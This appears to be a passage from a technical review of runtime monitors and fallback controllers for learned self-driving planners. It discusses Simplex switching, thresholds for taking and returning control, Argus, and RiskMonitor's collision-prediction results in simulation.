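| Cars cutting in on a highway | Trained on failures | 49% | 22% | 0.77 | 0.22 (0.04) |
| Junction without protected turns | Autoencoder | 23% | 33% | 0.71 | 0.27 (0.15) |
| Junction without protected turns | Trained on failures | 65% | 71% | 0.92 | 0.72 (0.15) |

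On the highway, the autoencoder was barely better than guessing. When a car cuts in too closely, the messages about positions and speeds are individually ordinary, but their combination is dangerous. This result is the clearest support for the critics, although it involves module messages rather than images or a network's activations.

The monitor trained on failures was still far from usable. The published precision and detection rates imply that it raised at least one alarm in 67 of the 75 highway test drives, of which only 25 ended in a collision. The autoencoder raised at least one in 74.

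Cheng, Briand and Xie also ran six more hours of simulation on scenarios similar to those where their monitor's predictions had been worst, and retrained it. It then detected 31% of the unsafe highway frames it had missed before, and 48% of those at the junction. The same procedure hardly changed the results of the autoencoder, which could not learn from failures.

Real crashes could also supply examples. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, used AI models to explain what went wrong in recordings such as dashcam videos of crashes, then group the explanations into recurring kinds of failure. A runtime monitor can use these descriptions to check for the same kinds of failure. The method sets aside crashes that fit no existing group as possible new kinds, so it can still identify a new kind only after such crashes have happened.

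The *EvoEye* comparison doesn't show whether a failure-trained monitor misses new kinds of failure, because its training and test drives came from the same two scenarios. A direct test would leave one kind of failure, such as collisions with pedestrians, out of training and then check which monitor warned of it. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) makes a related case for testing classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, since a system in use receives both. A test of driving monitors would also need harmless unfamiliar scenes, so that a monitor couldn't do well by flagging everything new.

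## When to take control and when to return it

In the Udacity tests, the car kept driving after every alarm so the researchers could see whether a failure followed. In a working car, an alarm helps only if a fallback can take over and still prevent the crash. Control engineers studied this kind of switch to a fallback long before anyone trained a monitor on a driving network's activations.

### An untrusted controller with a trusted one in reserve

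*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, which lets engineers upgrade the software of a running factory or defence system without trusting the new version. A complex controller runs the system. A simpler, trusted controller stands by, and a decision rule switches to it if the complex one brings the system too close to danger. The team invited visitors to insert bugs into demonstration software that balanced an upright pendulum, and reported that the bugs could not degrade the balancing. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

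Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that a command is safe to execute, right or wrong, as long as the system stays within the region that the trusted controller can handle. The decision rule therefore doesn't have to judge whether each command is correct, which is often impossible. The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its advanced flight controller should keep the aircraft within the limits of a simpler controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747.

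*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "admissible" if it breaks no safety limit, and "recoverable" if the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car doing 50 km/h ten metres from a wall is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because it is too late to brake. The switching rule acts only once per time step, so engineers set the switching point back from the edge of the recoverable states by the furthest the system can travel in one step. For a car at 50 km/h with ten decisions a second, that is 1.4 metres.

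### How early the alarm has to come

The same idea gives a timing condition for any monitor:

warning time > detection time + switching time + manoeuvre time.

The warning time runs from the first sign of danger in the monitor's input to the crash that would happen if the policy kept driving. Detection includes computing the score and, if the designer requires it, waiting for several high scores in a row. Lead time starts at the alarm, so it only has to cover the switch and the manoeuvre.

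Suppose the fallback brakes at a steady a = 6 m/s² from v = 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. Then

stopping time = v/a = 2.3 seconds, and stopping distance = v²/2a = 16 metres.

With no delays, a warning of 2.3 seconds lets the car stop before the crash would have happened. A stationary obstacle requires only 1.2 seconds of warning, because that is how long the car would take to cover its 16-metre stopping distance at an unchanged 50 km/h. Any delay adds an equal amount to the warning needed.

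| Delay before braking | What might cause it | Distance to a stop | Minimum warning, stationary obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | nothing | 16 m | 1.2 s |
| 0.5 s | a program that waits for several high scores | 23 m | 1.7 s |
| 6 s | a human, using the DAVE-2 team's allowance for a takeover | 99 m | 7.2 s |
| 30 s | a human, at the upper end of the evidence Kuhn cites | 433 m | 31 s |

The Swiss failure predictor was meant to predict failures two seconds ahead. That would leave a program at most 0.8 seconds for everything that has to happen before the brakes engage. At 100 km/h, two seconds wouldn't be enough even without delays, because the stopping distance rises to 64 metres, which a car at that speed covers in 2.3 seconds.

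Sha and colleagues deliberately designed Simplex to judge a controller by the state of the system it controls, not by the controller's internal state, so that engineers could replace one program with a completely different one. An activation monitor doesn't fit this design well because it depends on one particular network's internals. It might detect trouble before the car's position shows any, but its learned score isn't guaranteed to rise while the car can still stop.

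Engineers could run an activation monitor alongside a Simplex rule. The monitor would switch early, when there is still time for a gentle response, and the rule would switch at the last recoverable moment. If the monitor failed to raise an alarm, the car would then brake hard instead of crashing, provided that the rule was using accurate obstacle positions.

### Why one threshold makes control flip back and forth

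The system also needs a rule for returning control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module returns control once the system is "safe and stable". SafeDAgger has no such requirement and applies the same threshold to every frame, whichever policy is driving.

The scores below are invented for illustration. In the last column, the threshold for taking control is 0.5, and the policy gets control back only after the score falls below 0.3.

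| Frame | Score | Single threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | policy | policy |
| 2 | 0.55 | fallback | fallback |
| 3 | 0.45 | policy | fallback |
| 4 | 0.60 | fallback | fallback |
| 5 | 0.48 | policy | fallback |
| 6 | 0.52 | fallback | fallback |
| 7 | 0.40 | policy | fallback |
| 8 | 0.35 | policy | fallback |
| 9 | 0.25 | policy | policy |

Control switches six times with the single threshold and twice with separate thresholds for taking and returning control, but with separate thresholds the fallback drives for seven frames instead of three. Engineers call the gap between the thresholds a hysteresis band. Household thermostats also use one to avoid frequent switching.

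LazyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues built on SafeDAgger, also has a band of this kind but checks the lower threshold differently. The supervisor takes over when a classifier predicts that the robot's action will differ from the supervisor's by more than a set amount. From then on, the robot's proposed action is compared with the supervisor's actual action, so no prediction is needed. The robot gets control back only when the difference falls below a second, usually smaller, amount. If this second cutoff were a tenth of SafeDAgger's 0.0025, the policy's steering would have to come within about 0.016 of the reference driver's, instead of 0.05.

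None of the experiments involved driving.

| Task | Return cutoff, relative to the first | Reduction in switches compared with SafeDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" | one tenth | 79% |
| Simulated two-legged walker | one tenth | 56% |
| Simulated four-legged "ant" | one half | 46% |
| Simulated fabric smoothing | equal | fewer switches, shown only in a plot |
| Real robot arm folding fabric | equal | 60% |

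The robot arm succeeded in eight of ten trials, compared with two under SafeDAgger's rule. The two cutoffs were equal in both fabric tasks, so a hysteresis band can't explain the improvement. The robot did better because it got control back based on the measured disagreement instead of the classifier's prediction, which tended to end the human's turns too early. Both remaining failures were missed alarms, which a different rule for returning control would not have prevented.

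According to the paper's appendix, the classifier in the fabric tasks used the policy's own convolutional layers, which the team had frozen. The robot-arm trials therefore tested an activation monitor together with a fallback, though not in a car.

Hoque and colleagues measure the supervisor's burden as

B = L × C + D,

where C is the number of switches, D is the number of actions the supervisor takes, and L is the time one switch costs, measured in actions. Over the ten robot-arm trials, SafeDAgger's rule needed 53 switches and 34 human actions, and LazyDAgger needed 21 and 43. LazyDAgger's burden is lower whenever a switch takes longer than 0.28 of an action. For the simulated ant the break-even point was 7.6 actions, so with a fallback that can take over instantly, SafeDAgger's frequent short interventions may cost less.

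In a car, comparing the policy with the fallback works only if the fallback drives as the policy should. An emergency brake's output will always differ from that of a policy that would keep driving. Agreement can also be a coincidence. On a straight road, almost any policy will match the human's steering for a few frames, even if it can't handle the next bend.

### Argus: several results before each switch

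Argus doesn't take or return control based on a single frame. Wang, Lu and colleagues (*ARGUS*, 2025) designed it for end-to-end planners such as VAD. It checks the planner's output and doesn't use its activations. A hazard monitor calculates where the planned path would take the car over the next three seconds, predicts how other road users will move, and checks for overlaps. It needs a map of the surroundings, which a separate network, BEVFormer, builds from the camera images.

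The monitor stores its recent yes-or-no results in four short lists, or buffers.

| Buffer | What counts as a hazard | When control changes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A predicted collision that is not receding | Fallback takes over after 4 hazards in the last 5 results |
| Stop signal | The path runs a red light or stop sign | Same rule |
| Stalling | The car is stationary where it has no reason to stop | Fallback takes over when every result is a hazard |
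| Recovery | Any of these hazards | Planner resumes after 20 results without a hazard |

A predicted collision counts only if the expected time of impact is no later than in the previous prediction. If the expected impact moves later, the planner may already be avoiding the collision. According to the paper, the number of hazards must "exceed" the threshold. However, one tested setting has a buffer of one and a threshold of one, which could never trigger under that rule, so the number presumably only has to be at least equal to the threshold.

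While the fallback drives, the planner keeps producing paths and the monitor keeps checking them. The 20 safe results therefore show that the planner's current paths look safe, not just that the fallback has moved the car out of danger. In a simulator running at 20 frames a second, the 20 results cover about a second if the monitor checks every frame.

Wang and colleagues tested Argus in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, on 220 short routes with hazards such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars. The planners were VAD, TCP and UniAD. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each violation.

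| Planner | Routes completed without a violation | Driving score | Collisions per km | Collisions per km with perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% → 32.7% | 39.3 → 60.2 | 8.2 → 4.3 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | 14.1% → 39.6% | 44.6 → 68.6 | 10.7 → 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 17.3% → 39.1% | 43.3 → 67.0 | 10.7 → 5.2 | 4.1 |

Argus roughly halved the collision rate. The abstract's figure of a 150% improvement in driving score is less informative because it averages a 54% gain on these routes with a 247% gain on 20 long routes. On the long routes, scores rose from below 1 to about 2 out of 100, and no planner finished any route.

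The last column shows the results when the simulator supplied the exact positions of everything around the car. About four collisions per kilometre remained, so errors in BEVFormer's map explain only a small part of the collisions. The rest must have other causes, such as wrong predictions of how other road users would move, late takeovers or the fallback's own driving.

Wang and colleagues also argue formally that Argus keeps the car safe if its perception and predictions are accurate, but they assume that the fallback can restore safety by the next frame. A Simplex rule would switch while the trusted controller can still prevent a crash, but Argus never checks whether its fallback can do so.

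The planner's slowness makes this more serious. UniAD took 535 milliseconds per frame on the test computers, and the monitor took about 365. If the software ran at that pace in a real car, four hazardous plans and the check of the last one would take about two seconds. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 27 metres in that time and then need 16 metres to stop. To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, the monitor would have to predict the collision 3.1 seconds ahead, but it predicts only three seconds ahead. CARLA's standard benchmark pauses the simulated world while the software computes, so the tests probably didn't include this delay.

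The team also varied the buffers, using UniAD on ten routes.

| Hazards needed to take control | Safe results needed to return it | Takeovers that were necessary | Violations preceded by a takeover | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20 | 30% | 100% | 78.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 75.2 |
| 4 of 5 | 20 | 67% | 100% | 83.6 |
| 4 of 5 | 40 | 67% | 100% | 79.7 |
| 8 of 10 | 20 | 60% | 50% | 64.6 |

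A monitor that waited for eight hazard results before taking control missed half the violations. Taking control after a single hazard result caught them all, but 70% of the takeovers were unnecessary. The score was higher when control returned after 20 safe results than after 10 or 40, although with only ten routes, differences of a few points may be chance.

The same switching logic could serve an activation monitor. Each entry in the takeover buffer would record whether the monitor's score exceeded a threshold, and each entry in the recovery buffer would record whether the score was below a lower threshold. Unlike Argus's monitor, an activation monitor that produces a single score wouldn't identify the type of hazard, so the fallback would have to identify it.

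### What should take over

Argus's fallback is a rule-based driver. It plots a route around stationary obstacles and sets its speed with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that uses the distance and relative speed of the vehicle in front. It also applies the formula to pedestrians, obstacles and stop lines in the car's path, and drives at the lowest resulting speed.

On the ten test routes with UniAD, the plain formula produced 12.3 collisions per kilometre and a driving score of 52.9. With both additions, there were no collisions and the score rose to 83.6. A monitor's closed-loop results can therefore depend as much on the fallback as on the alarms.

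The formula's settings suit a simulator better than a road. They include a "comfortable" braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on dry asphalt. Gentler settings would make the car start braking earlier, so the fallback would need more warning. A rule-based driver also needs the positions of everything around the car, so a car with an activation monitor would need a second perception system.

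In some tasks, a fixed manoeuvre is enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground by rolling and then pulling up. Braking is a simple response for a car, but on a busy road the risk from a needless stop depends on how hard the car brakes. If a car brakes at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h, and the driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 6 m/s², the second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 32 km/h. If the first car brakes at only 3 m/s² and the second driver still brakes at 6 m/s², they stay at least 7 metres apart, but the first car needs 32 metres to stop instead of 16.

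Wang and colleagues cite an incident report about a tunnel pile-up that happened after a Tesla, allegedly in self-driving mode, braked suddenly. Their system, Argus, would often raise false alarms on a real road. Averaged over the three planners, about 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary, meaning no violation followed within three seconds. Most of these takeovers need not cause an emergency stop, because the rule-based driver can often keep going.

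Stopping may also leave the car stuck, so Argus treats a stationary car as a hazard. *AutoAgent0* (2026) lets an AI model choose between manoeuvres such as braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle and reversing, and applies a rule-based check to each proposed path. In CARLA it almost eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals, but in some cases the car avoided a collision and ended up stationary because no manoeuvre passed the check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most safety switches concentrate on dangers like collisions, not on whether the vehicle can finish its trip.

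A human can handle situations that no rule covers, but is the slowest fallback to take over. Hoque and colleagues cite research suggesting that frequent switches make it harder for a supervisor to keep track of the situation. The choice of fallback depends partly on the level of automation. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* says that a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise, can respond to a failure by returning control to the driver. At Levels 3 and 4, the car must keep operating safely until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition".

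### Switching in a production car

At least one production car, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, switches between a learned driving system and a conventional one. The learned system is Alpamayo, which NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in January 2026 and called the first "thinking, reasoning autonomous vehicle AI", according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). In the transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, Huang said that nobody could know such a system was perfectly safe without driving it forever. The CLA therefore also runs a traceable driving system that took NVIDIA six or seven years to build.

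Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between Alpamayo and the conventional system. Alpamayo drives if the evaluator is confident that it can do so safely, and otherwise the conventional system takes control. This closely resembles Simplex, except that Huang described the decision as depending on confidence rather than on whether the conventional system could still recover.

NVIDIA's announcement of the CLA software likewise describes an end-to-end system for "core driving" and a parallel classical system for redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA's later description of its Halos safety software lists automatic emergency braking among the rule-based functions that act as guardrails for AI models. The company calls the CLA's system "Level 2++", so a human driver remains responsible.

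Neither Huang's keynote nor NVIDIA's product page for the software specifies what the evaluator reads, its thresholds, its false-alarm rate or the conditions under which Alpamayo gets control back. The evaluator could use Alpamayo's activations, but it could also check the planned path or compare the two systems' plans.

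## RiskMonitor: braking on a planner's internal signals

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full a monitor called RiskMonitor, which does a similar job to the CLA's evaluator. RiskMonitor reads the internal vectors of a frozen transformer planner, estimates whether the planned path will lead to a collision, and can brake the car to a standstill. The study first appeared in March 2025, and the figures here come from its November 2026 revision.

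### When a plan counts as a collision

The most detailed tests use UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. UniAD combines images from six cameras into an overhead map of the car's surroundings. It tracks road users on this map, predicts six possible paths for each one, and plans six waypoints covering the car's next three seconds. In the process, it computes a planning token for the car and a motion token for each possible path of each road user. Each token is a vector of 256 numbers.

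During training, one penalty kept UniAD's plans close to the human driver's path. Another, the collision loss, kept them away from other road users. It draws a box around the car at each waypoint, enlarges the box by a safety margin, and adds up its overlaps with the boxes around everyone else:

collision loss = Σ overlap(car's enlarged box at time t, road user i's box at time t), summed over all t and i.

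RiskMonitor labels a case as a failure if this sum, calculated from the other road users' recorded paths, is above zero. Xiong and colleagues describe the margin as 1 metre, so many of their "collisions" are near misses. That figure is worth checking before rebuilding the label, because in Hu and colleagues' formula a 1-metre margin adds a metre to the box's total length and width, or only half a metre on each side. The boxes also stay parallel to the map's axes, so a car 4.1 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, turned by 45°, counts as a square with sides of about 4.2 metres.

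By this label, 7.4% to 8.1% of plans collide, depending on the planner. UniAD's published collision rate is only 0.31%, but it is measured after a final step that moves the waypoints away from predicted obstacles, which the label leaves out. Without that step, the published rate is about 0.7%, so the generous boxes must explain most of the gap.

Unlike SafeDAgger's label, this one doesn't penalise a plan just for differing from an expert's. But the other road users can't react to the plan, so if the planner stops where the human drove on, the label may record a collision with the car behind, even though its driver would have braked in reality.

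### Learning to predict another network's loss

RiskMonitor uses loss prediction, which Yoo and Kweon (2019) proposed in *Learning Loss for Active Learning* as a way to choose which images people should label next. They attached a small network to several layers of an image-recognition network and trained it to predict the main network's loss on each image. People then labelled the images with the highest predicted losses.

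Yoo and Kweon trained the two networks together, so the values the small network had to predict kept changing as the main network learned and its losses shrank. Predicting the losses directly worked badly, so they trained the small network to compare images in pairs. It had to score the image with the higher loss at least 1 point above the other. Scoring the higher-loss image 3.0 and the other 1.5 brought no penalty, while scores of 2.0 and 1.5 brought a penalty of 0.5.

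RiskMonitor avoids the problem because its planner is already trained. It also predicts only whether the collision loss is positive, not how large it is. The size of the loss is a poor guide to severity because it doesn't account for speed, so a bump at walking pace can produce as much overlap as a crash at 50 km/h.

The monitor was trained on the same 700 scenes as the planners. Hecker and colleagues had kept separate recordings for their failure predictor because a network usually makes smaller errors on examples it has trained on. Xiong and colleagues tested their monitor only on other scenes. When they plotted UniAD's planning tokens, many training and test scenes fell into different regions, and one gap among the training scenes contained many false alarms. They warn that the monitor may do worse on new drives than on familiar ones.

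### Tokens alone, or tokens and geometry

RiskMonitor-T reads only the tokens. It first merges each road user's motion tokens into one. A cross-attention step then scores each merged token against the planning token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If three road users had scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The monitor combines information from all three in those proportions, and a small network converts the result into a risk score between 0 and 1.

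RiskMonitor-G also uses the paths that the planner has already worked out. For each road user it computes 119 numbers.

| Numbers | What they describe |
|---|---|
| 24 | Gap between the car's planned position and the road user's most likely position at six moments, in two coordinate systems |
| 72 | The same gap for all six predicted paths |
| 6 | Probability of each path |
| 17 | The road user's size, heading, type, current position and detection confidence |

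One small network adds this information to the road user's token before the cross-attention step. Another gives each road user a separate score, and the monitor adds the highest of these to its overall score:

risk = σ(overall score + highest road-user score),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. An overall score of −3 gives a risk of 5% by itself. A single road user with a score of 4 raises it to 73%, but ten road users with scores of 0.4 raise it only to 7%. This makes sense for collisions, because hitting one road user is enough.

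RiskMonitor-T reads only activations, while RiskMonitor-G also reads the planner's outputs. The difference matters most on UniAD, where both versions read the planning token before the planner's last three attention layers add more information from the overhead map. RiskMonitor-T therefore has to assess an unfinished plan, while RiskMonitor-G also has the finished waypoints.

### Training on rare collisions

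The data has about 12 safe frames for every collision frame, so a monitor that always output "safe" would be right about 92% of the time. To counter this imbalance, Xiong and colleagues train four copies of the monitor and average their scores. Each copy is trained on all the collision frames but only a quarter of the safe ones, or about three safe frames per collision frame.

RiskMonitor also replaces ordinary cross-entropy with the focal loss, which multiplies the penalty by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the monitor gave to the correct label. When p is 0.9, the penalty falls from 0.11 to 0.001, but when p is 0.1, it falls only from 2.3 to 1.9. This keeps thousands of easy frames from having much influence on training. The loss also weights each collision frame three times as heavily as a safe one. With these changes, a score of 0.5 no longer means a 50% chance of a collision, so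 engineers have to choose the threshold from data.

RiskMonitor-T's training also includes mixup, which blends pairs of examples into new ones. Adding mixup to RiskMonitor-G's training lowered its average precision by 23 percentage points. The team suggests that blending the distances between cars in two unrelated scenes produces distances that no longer match the label.

### Four planners on recorded roads

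The open-loop tests used 150 test scenes of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. The team compared both monitors with a hand-written rule that applies the label's formula to the planner's predictions. The true future is unknown during a drive, so the rule assumes each road user will follow its most likely predicted path.

The brackets below give 95% intervals, calculated by resampling whole scenes because neighbouring frames are similar. Guessing would give an average precision of 0.07 to 0.08.

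| Planner | Measure | Rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | AUROC | 0.79 (0.73–0.84) | 0.82 (0.78–0.86) | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) |
| UniAD | Average precision | 0.37 (0.24–0.56) | 0.36 (0.25–0.47) | 0.62 (0.49–0.73) |
| VAD | AUROC | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) | 0.91 (0.88–0.93) |
| VAD | Average precision | 0.38 (0.28–0.47) | 0.40 (0.30–0.49) | 0.51 (0.41–0.60) |
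| GenAD | AUROC | 0.77 (0.72–0.81) | 0.87 (0.84–0.90) | 0.90 (0.87–0.93) |
| GenAD | Average precision | 0.44 (0.35–0.53) | 0.46 (0.37–0.55) | 0.56 (0.48–0.64) |
| SparseDrive | AUROC | 0.78 (0.72–0.83) | 0.88 (0.85–0.90) | 0.91 (0.88–0.93) |
| SparseDrive | Average precision | 0.48 (0.37–0.58) | 0.46 (0.36–0.55) | 0.55 (0.46–0.63) |

RiskMonitor-G beat RiskMonitor-T on every planner by both measures. It also beat the rule, although the difference in average precision on SparseDrive could be due to chance.

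RiskMonitor-T and the rule had about the same average precision but made different mistakes. The rule gives a score above zero only when a predicted path overlaps the plan. Most of those alarms are correct, but they cover only 45% to 61% of the collisions. Every other frame scores zero, so the rule can't rank those frames by risk. RiskMonitor-T can, which is why its AUROC is higher on three of the planners, though it makes more mistakes among its highest scores. The result for the tokens is still modest, because a trained monitor that reads them had no better average precision than a rule that needs no training.

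The team also added RiskMonitor-G's parts one at a time on UniAD. The geometry raised average precision by 17 points (95% interval 7 to 28), and the separate score for each road user added another 9 (3 to 14). Adding the overlaps that the rule calculates didn't help further, apparently because the monitor had already learned to work them out from the positions. Overall, RiskMonitor-G beat RiskMonitor-T by 26 points on UniAD and by 9 to 11 on the other planners. The larger lead on UniAD may be partly because both versions read its planning token at an early point.

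None of these variants removed the tokens while keeping the geometry, so the experiments don't isolate what the activations contribute. Advani and colleagues address that question directly.

Ensembles, which did best in the Udacity tests, were less useful here. The team retrained the later parts of UniAD and VAD five times and measured how far apart the five planned endpoints were. This spread predicted collisions only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60 for UniAD and 0.63 for VAD. The five versions shared the same object detection, so they all planned around the same detected objects. Counting how many of the five UniAD versions broke the hand-written rule worked better, but its average precision of 0.43 was still well below RiskMonitor-G's 0.62.

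### One false alarm every two minutes

Dangerous situations and false alarms usually last for several frames, so Xiong and colleagues also counted events. They treated consecutive collision frames as one episode and consecutive alarms as one alarm. An alarm was false if no collision frame occurred during it or in the next three seconds. An episode counted as detected if an alarm occurred during it or in the three seconds before it.

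The table shows the share of episodes detected when each monitor's threshold allows a given rate of false alarms.

| Planner | Monitor | One false alarm every 2 minutes | One a minute | Two a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Rule | 39% | 68% | 75% |
| UniAD | RiskMonitor-G | 53% | 69% | 84% |
| VAD | Rule | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| VAD | RiskMonitor-G | 34% | 46% | 71% |
| GenAD | Rule | 43% | 60% | 67% |
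| GenAD | RiskMonitor-G | 48% | 69% | 77% |
| SparseDrive | Rule | 44% | 66% | 70% |
| SparseDrive | RiskMonitor-G | 54% | 58% | 73% |

RiskMonitor-G missed about half of the episodes even at a setting that gave a false alarm every two minutes, a rate that would be intolerable in a car that brakes at each alarm. Its advantage over the rule also looks smaller here than in the frame-by-frame results, and was statistically significant at only four of the 12 settings. The count doesn't measure how early the alarms came, since an alarm near the end of an episode counts as much as one before the episode starts.

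The scenes add up to only 50 minutes of driving, which is too little to show whether a stricter threshold would make the monitor usable. As a rule of thumb, when an event never occurs in n hours, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n an hour at 95% confidence. So even if a monitor raised no false alarms in the test, its true rate could be as high as 3.6 an hour. Showing that the rate is below one an hour would take three hours without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one in 100 hours would take 300 hours.

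Those figures apply when engineers fix the threshold before the test. Xiong and colleagues set theirs on the same 50 minutes they used to count the alarms, which is fair for comparing monitors but tends to overstate how well they all perform. They say the results don't establish that the monitor is ready for use.

Engineers also cannot calculate an hourly false-alarm rate from the share of frames with false alarms. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) predicts when drivers will switch off an assistance system. The same threshold produced false alarms in 5.3% of short intervals but in 10.0% of the longer windows made up of them, and neither figure is a rate per hour.

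### Braking in NeuroNCAP

The team ran the closed-loop test in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) built from nuScenes recordings. It learns a three-dimensional model of a recorded street and renders what the cameras would see from wherever the car goes. Every scenario includes a vehicle that will hit the car after about four seconds unless the car brakes or steers. The vehicle is stationary in the car's lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side.

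UniAD often detects these vehicles and drives into them anyway. Ljungbergh and colleagues found that it located the stationary ones at least 97% of the time at 5 to 25 metres, but crashed in 88% of those scenarios without its final optimisation step. Theodoridis and colleagues would call these cognitive failures. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports similar failures in another simulator. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and a conventional planner using the same perception completed the route in 31 of them.

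Xiong and colleagues ran UniAD with its optimisation step and let each monitor trigger the brakes. The car braked at up to 6 m/s² the first time a monitor's score exceeded the threshold, and it did not resume driving. They trained the monitors and chose the thresholds on scenes other than the one being tested. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Scenario | Runs | No monitor | Rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
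|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 500 | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Head-on | 250 | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Crossing from the side | 250 | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average of the three | | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The alarms came early enough for braking to prevent many crashes. But almost all of RiskMonitor-G's advantage over the rule came from the head-on runs, and it was hardly better with stationary or crossing vehicles. The rule probably fails in the head-on runs because it relies on UniAD's forecasts, and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* found that these don't predict a car turning towards the planner's own.

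The head-on results are also the least certain. All 250 runs are slight variations on five scenes, so if the car went from always crashing to never crashing in just one scene, the crash rate would fall by 20 points. RiskMonitor-T's 12-point lead over RiskMonitor-G could come from one scene, and the study gives no uncertainty intervals for the braking results.

It is surprising that braking helped at all in these runs, because Ljungbergh and colleagues designed them so that a car could avoid the crash only by steering. Braking probably helped because the other vehicle follows a fixed path and never reacts, so a car that stops early may not reach the point where the two paths were meant to meet. A real driver who had drifted out of lane might behave quite differently.

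### The missing cost of needless braking

Every NeuroNCAP scenario is dangerous, so a monitor isn't penalized for braking too readily. The simulator also removes all other moving vehicles, so none can hit the car from behind. NeuroNCAP doesn't consider whether the car reaches its destination either, which can hide failures to complete the route. In one of the CARLA tests in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), emergency braking kept the car safe but no run completed the route, partly because the test ended as soon as the car stopped.

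Comparing RiskMonitor-G's collision rate with that of a car that braked at the first step of every run would have shown whether the monitor's timing mattered. Such a car would probably rarely hit stationary vehicles. At 50 km/h, a vehicle four seconds ahead is 56 metres away, and the car needs about 17 metres to stop under the simulator's braking rule.

There is some evidence that the monitors braked too readily. In the scenes used to choose the braking thresholds, RiskMonitor-G flagged 6% to 20% of safe frames at those thresholds, and RiskMonitor-T flagged 7% to 25%. On an ordinary road, at two frames a second, such a monitor would probably raise a false alarm within a minute, and the car would then stop permanently.

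Some of these alarms may concern plans the car would never have followed, because the monitors learn to judge UniAD's plan before the optimisation step, while the car drives the optimised plan. RiskMonitor may therefore brake for a predicted collision that the optimisation has already removed. The optimisation can also cause a collision. Ljungbergh and colleagues saw cases in which it steered the car into the other vehicle and sped it up just before impact.

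Another NeuroNCAP result looks better than it would on a road, because half of the simulated frames were collisions. RiskMonitor-G caught 50% of the collisions, and 95% of its alarms were correct. On nuScenes, the equivalent share of correct alarms for UniAD was 63%. Almost all of this difference comes from how common collisions are. The 95% implies a false-positive rate of about 2.7%. At that rate, 62% of alarms would be correct if collisions made up 8.1% of the frames, as they do on nuScenes.

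The simulator also leaves out delays, which would matter on a road with a planner as slow as UniAD.

### Objects the planner never detected

A monitor that reads a planner's tokens might miss whatever the planner misses. Xiong and colleagues tested this by identifying the object involved in each nuScenes collision and checking whether the planner had detected it within 2 metres of its true position. The planner had failed to do so in 10.6% to 20.7% of the collisions.

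The table shows how many of these each monitor caught at a false-positive rate of 10%. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Planner | Collisions with undetected objects | Caught by RiskMonitor-T | Caught by RiskMonitor-G | Share caught when the object was detected (T, G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 40 | 5 | 7 | 57%, 79% |
| VAD | 96 | 41 | 72 | 57%, 70% |
| GenAD | 58 | 28 | 37 | 66%, 77% |
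| SparseDrive | 58 | 30 | 45 | 65%, 73% |

On UniAD, the monitors missed most collisions with objects that the planner had failed to detect. RiskMonitor-G caught about four in five collisions with detected objects but fewer than one in five with undetected ones. In one simulated run, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead, and RiskMonitor-T gave no warning before the crash.

The results for the other three planners are more encouraging, but "undetected" may mean something weaker there. UniAD passes on only the road users it is tracking. For the others, the monitors read the 100 most promising candidates, including many that the planner has little confidence in. An object that counts as undetected may therefore still have a token and a rough position, which would explain how RiskMonitor-G can use geometry to catch it. Such cases don't test what happens when the planner has no trace of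 the object.

The tokens seem to carry some information about missed objects. Even on UniAD, RiskMonitor-T ranked a collision with an undetected object above a random safe frame 83% of the time, about the same as for detected objects. But its scores for collisions with undetected objects were rarely high enough to set off an alarm. The monitor may have picked up traces of the objects, or it may just have responded to busy streets, where collisions are more common.

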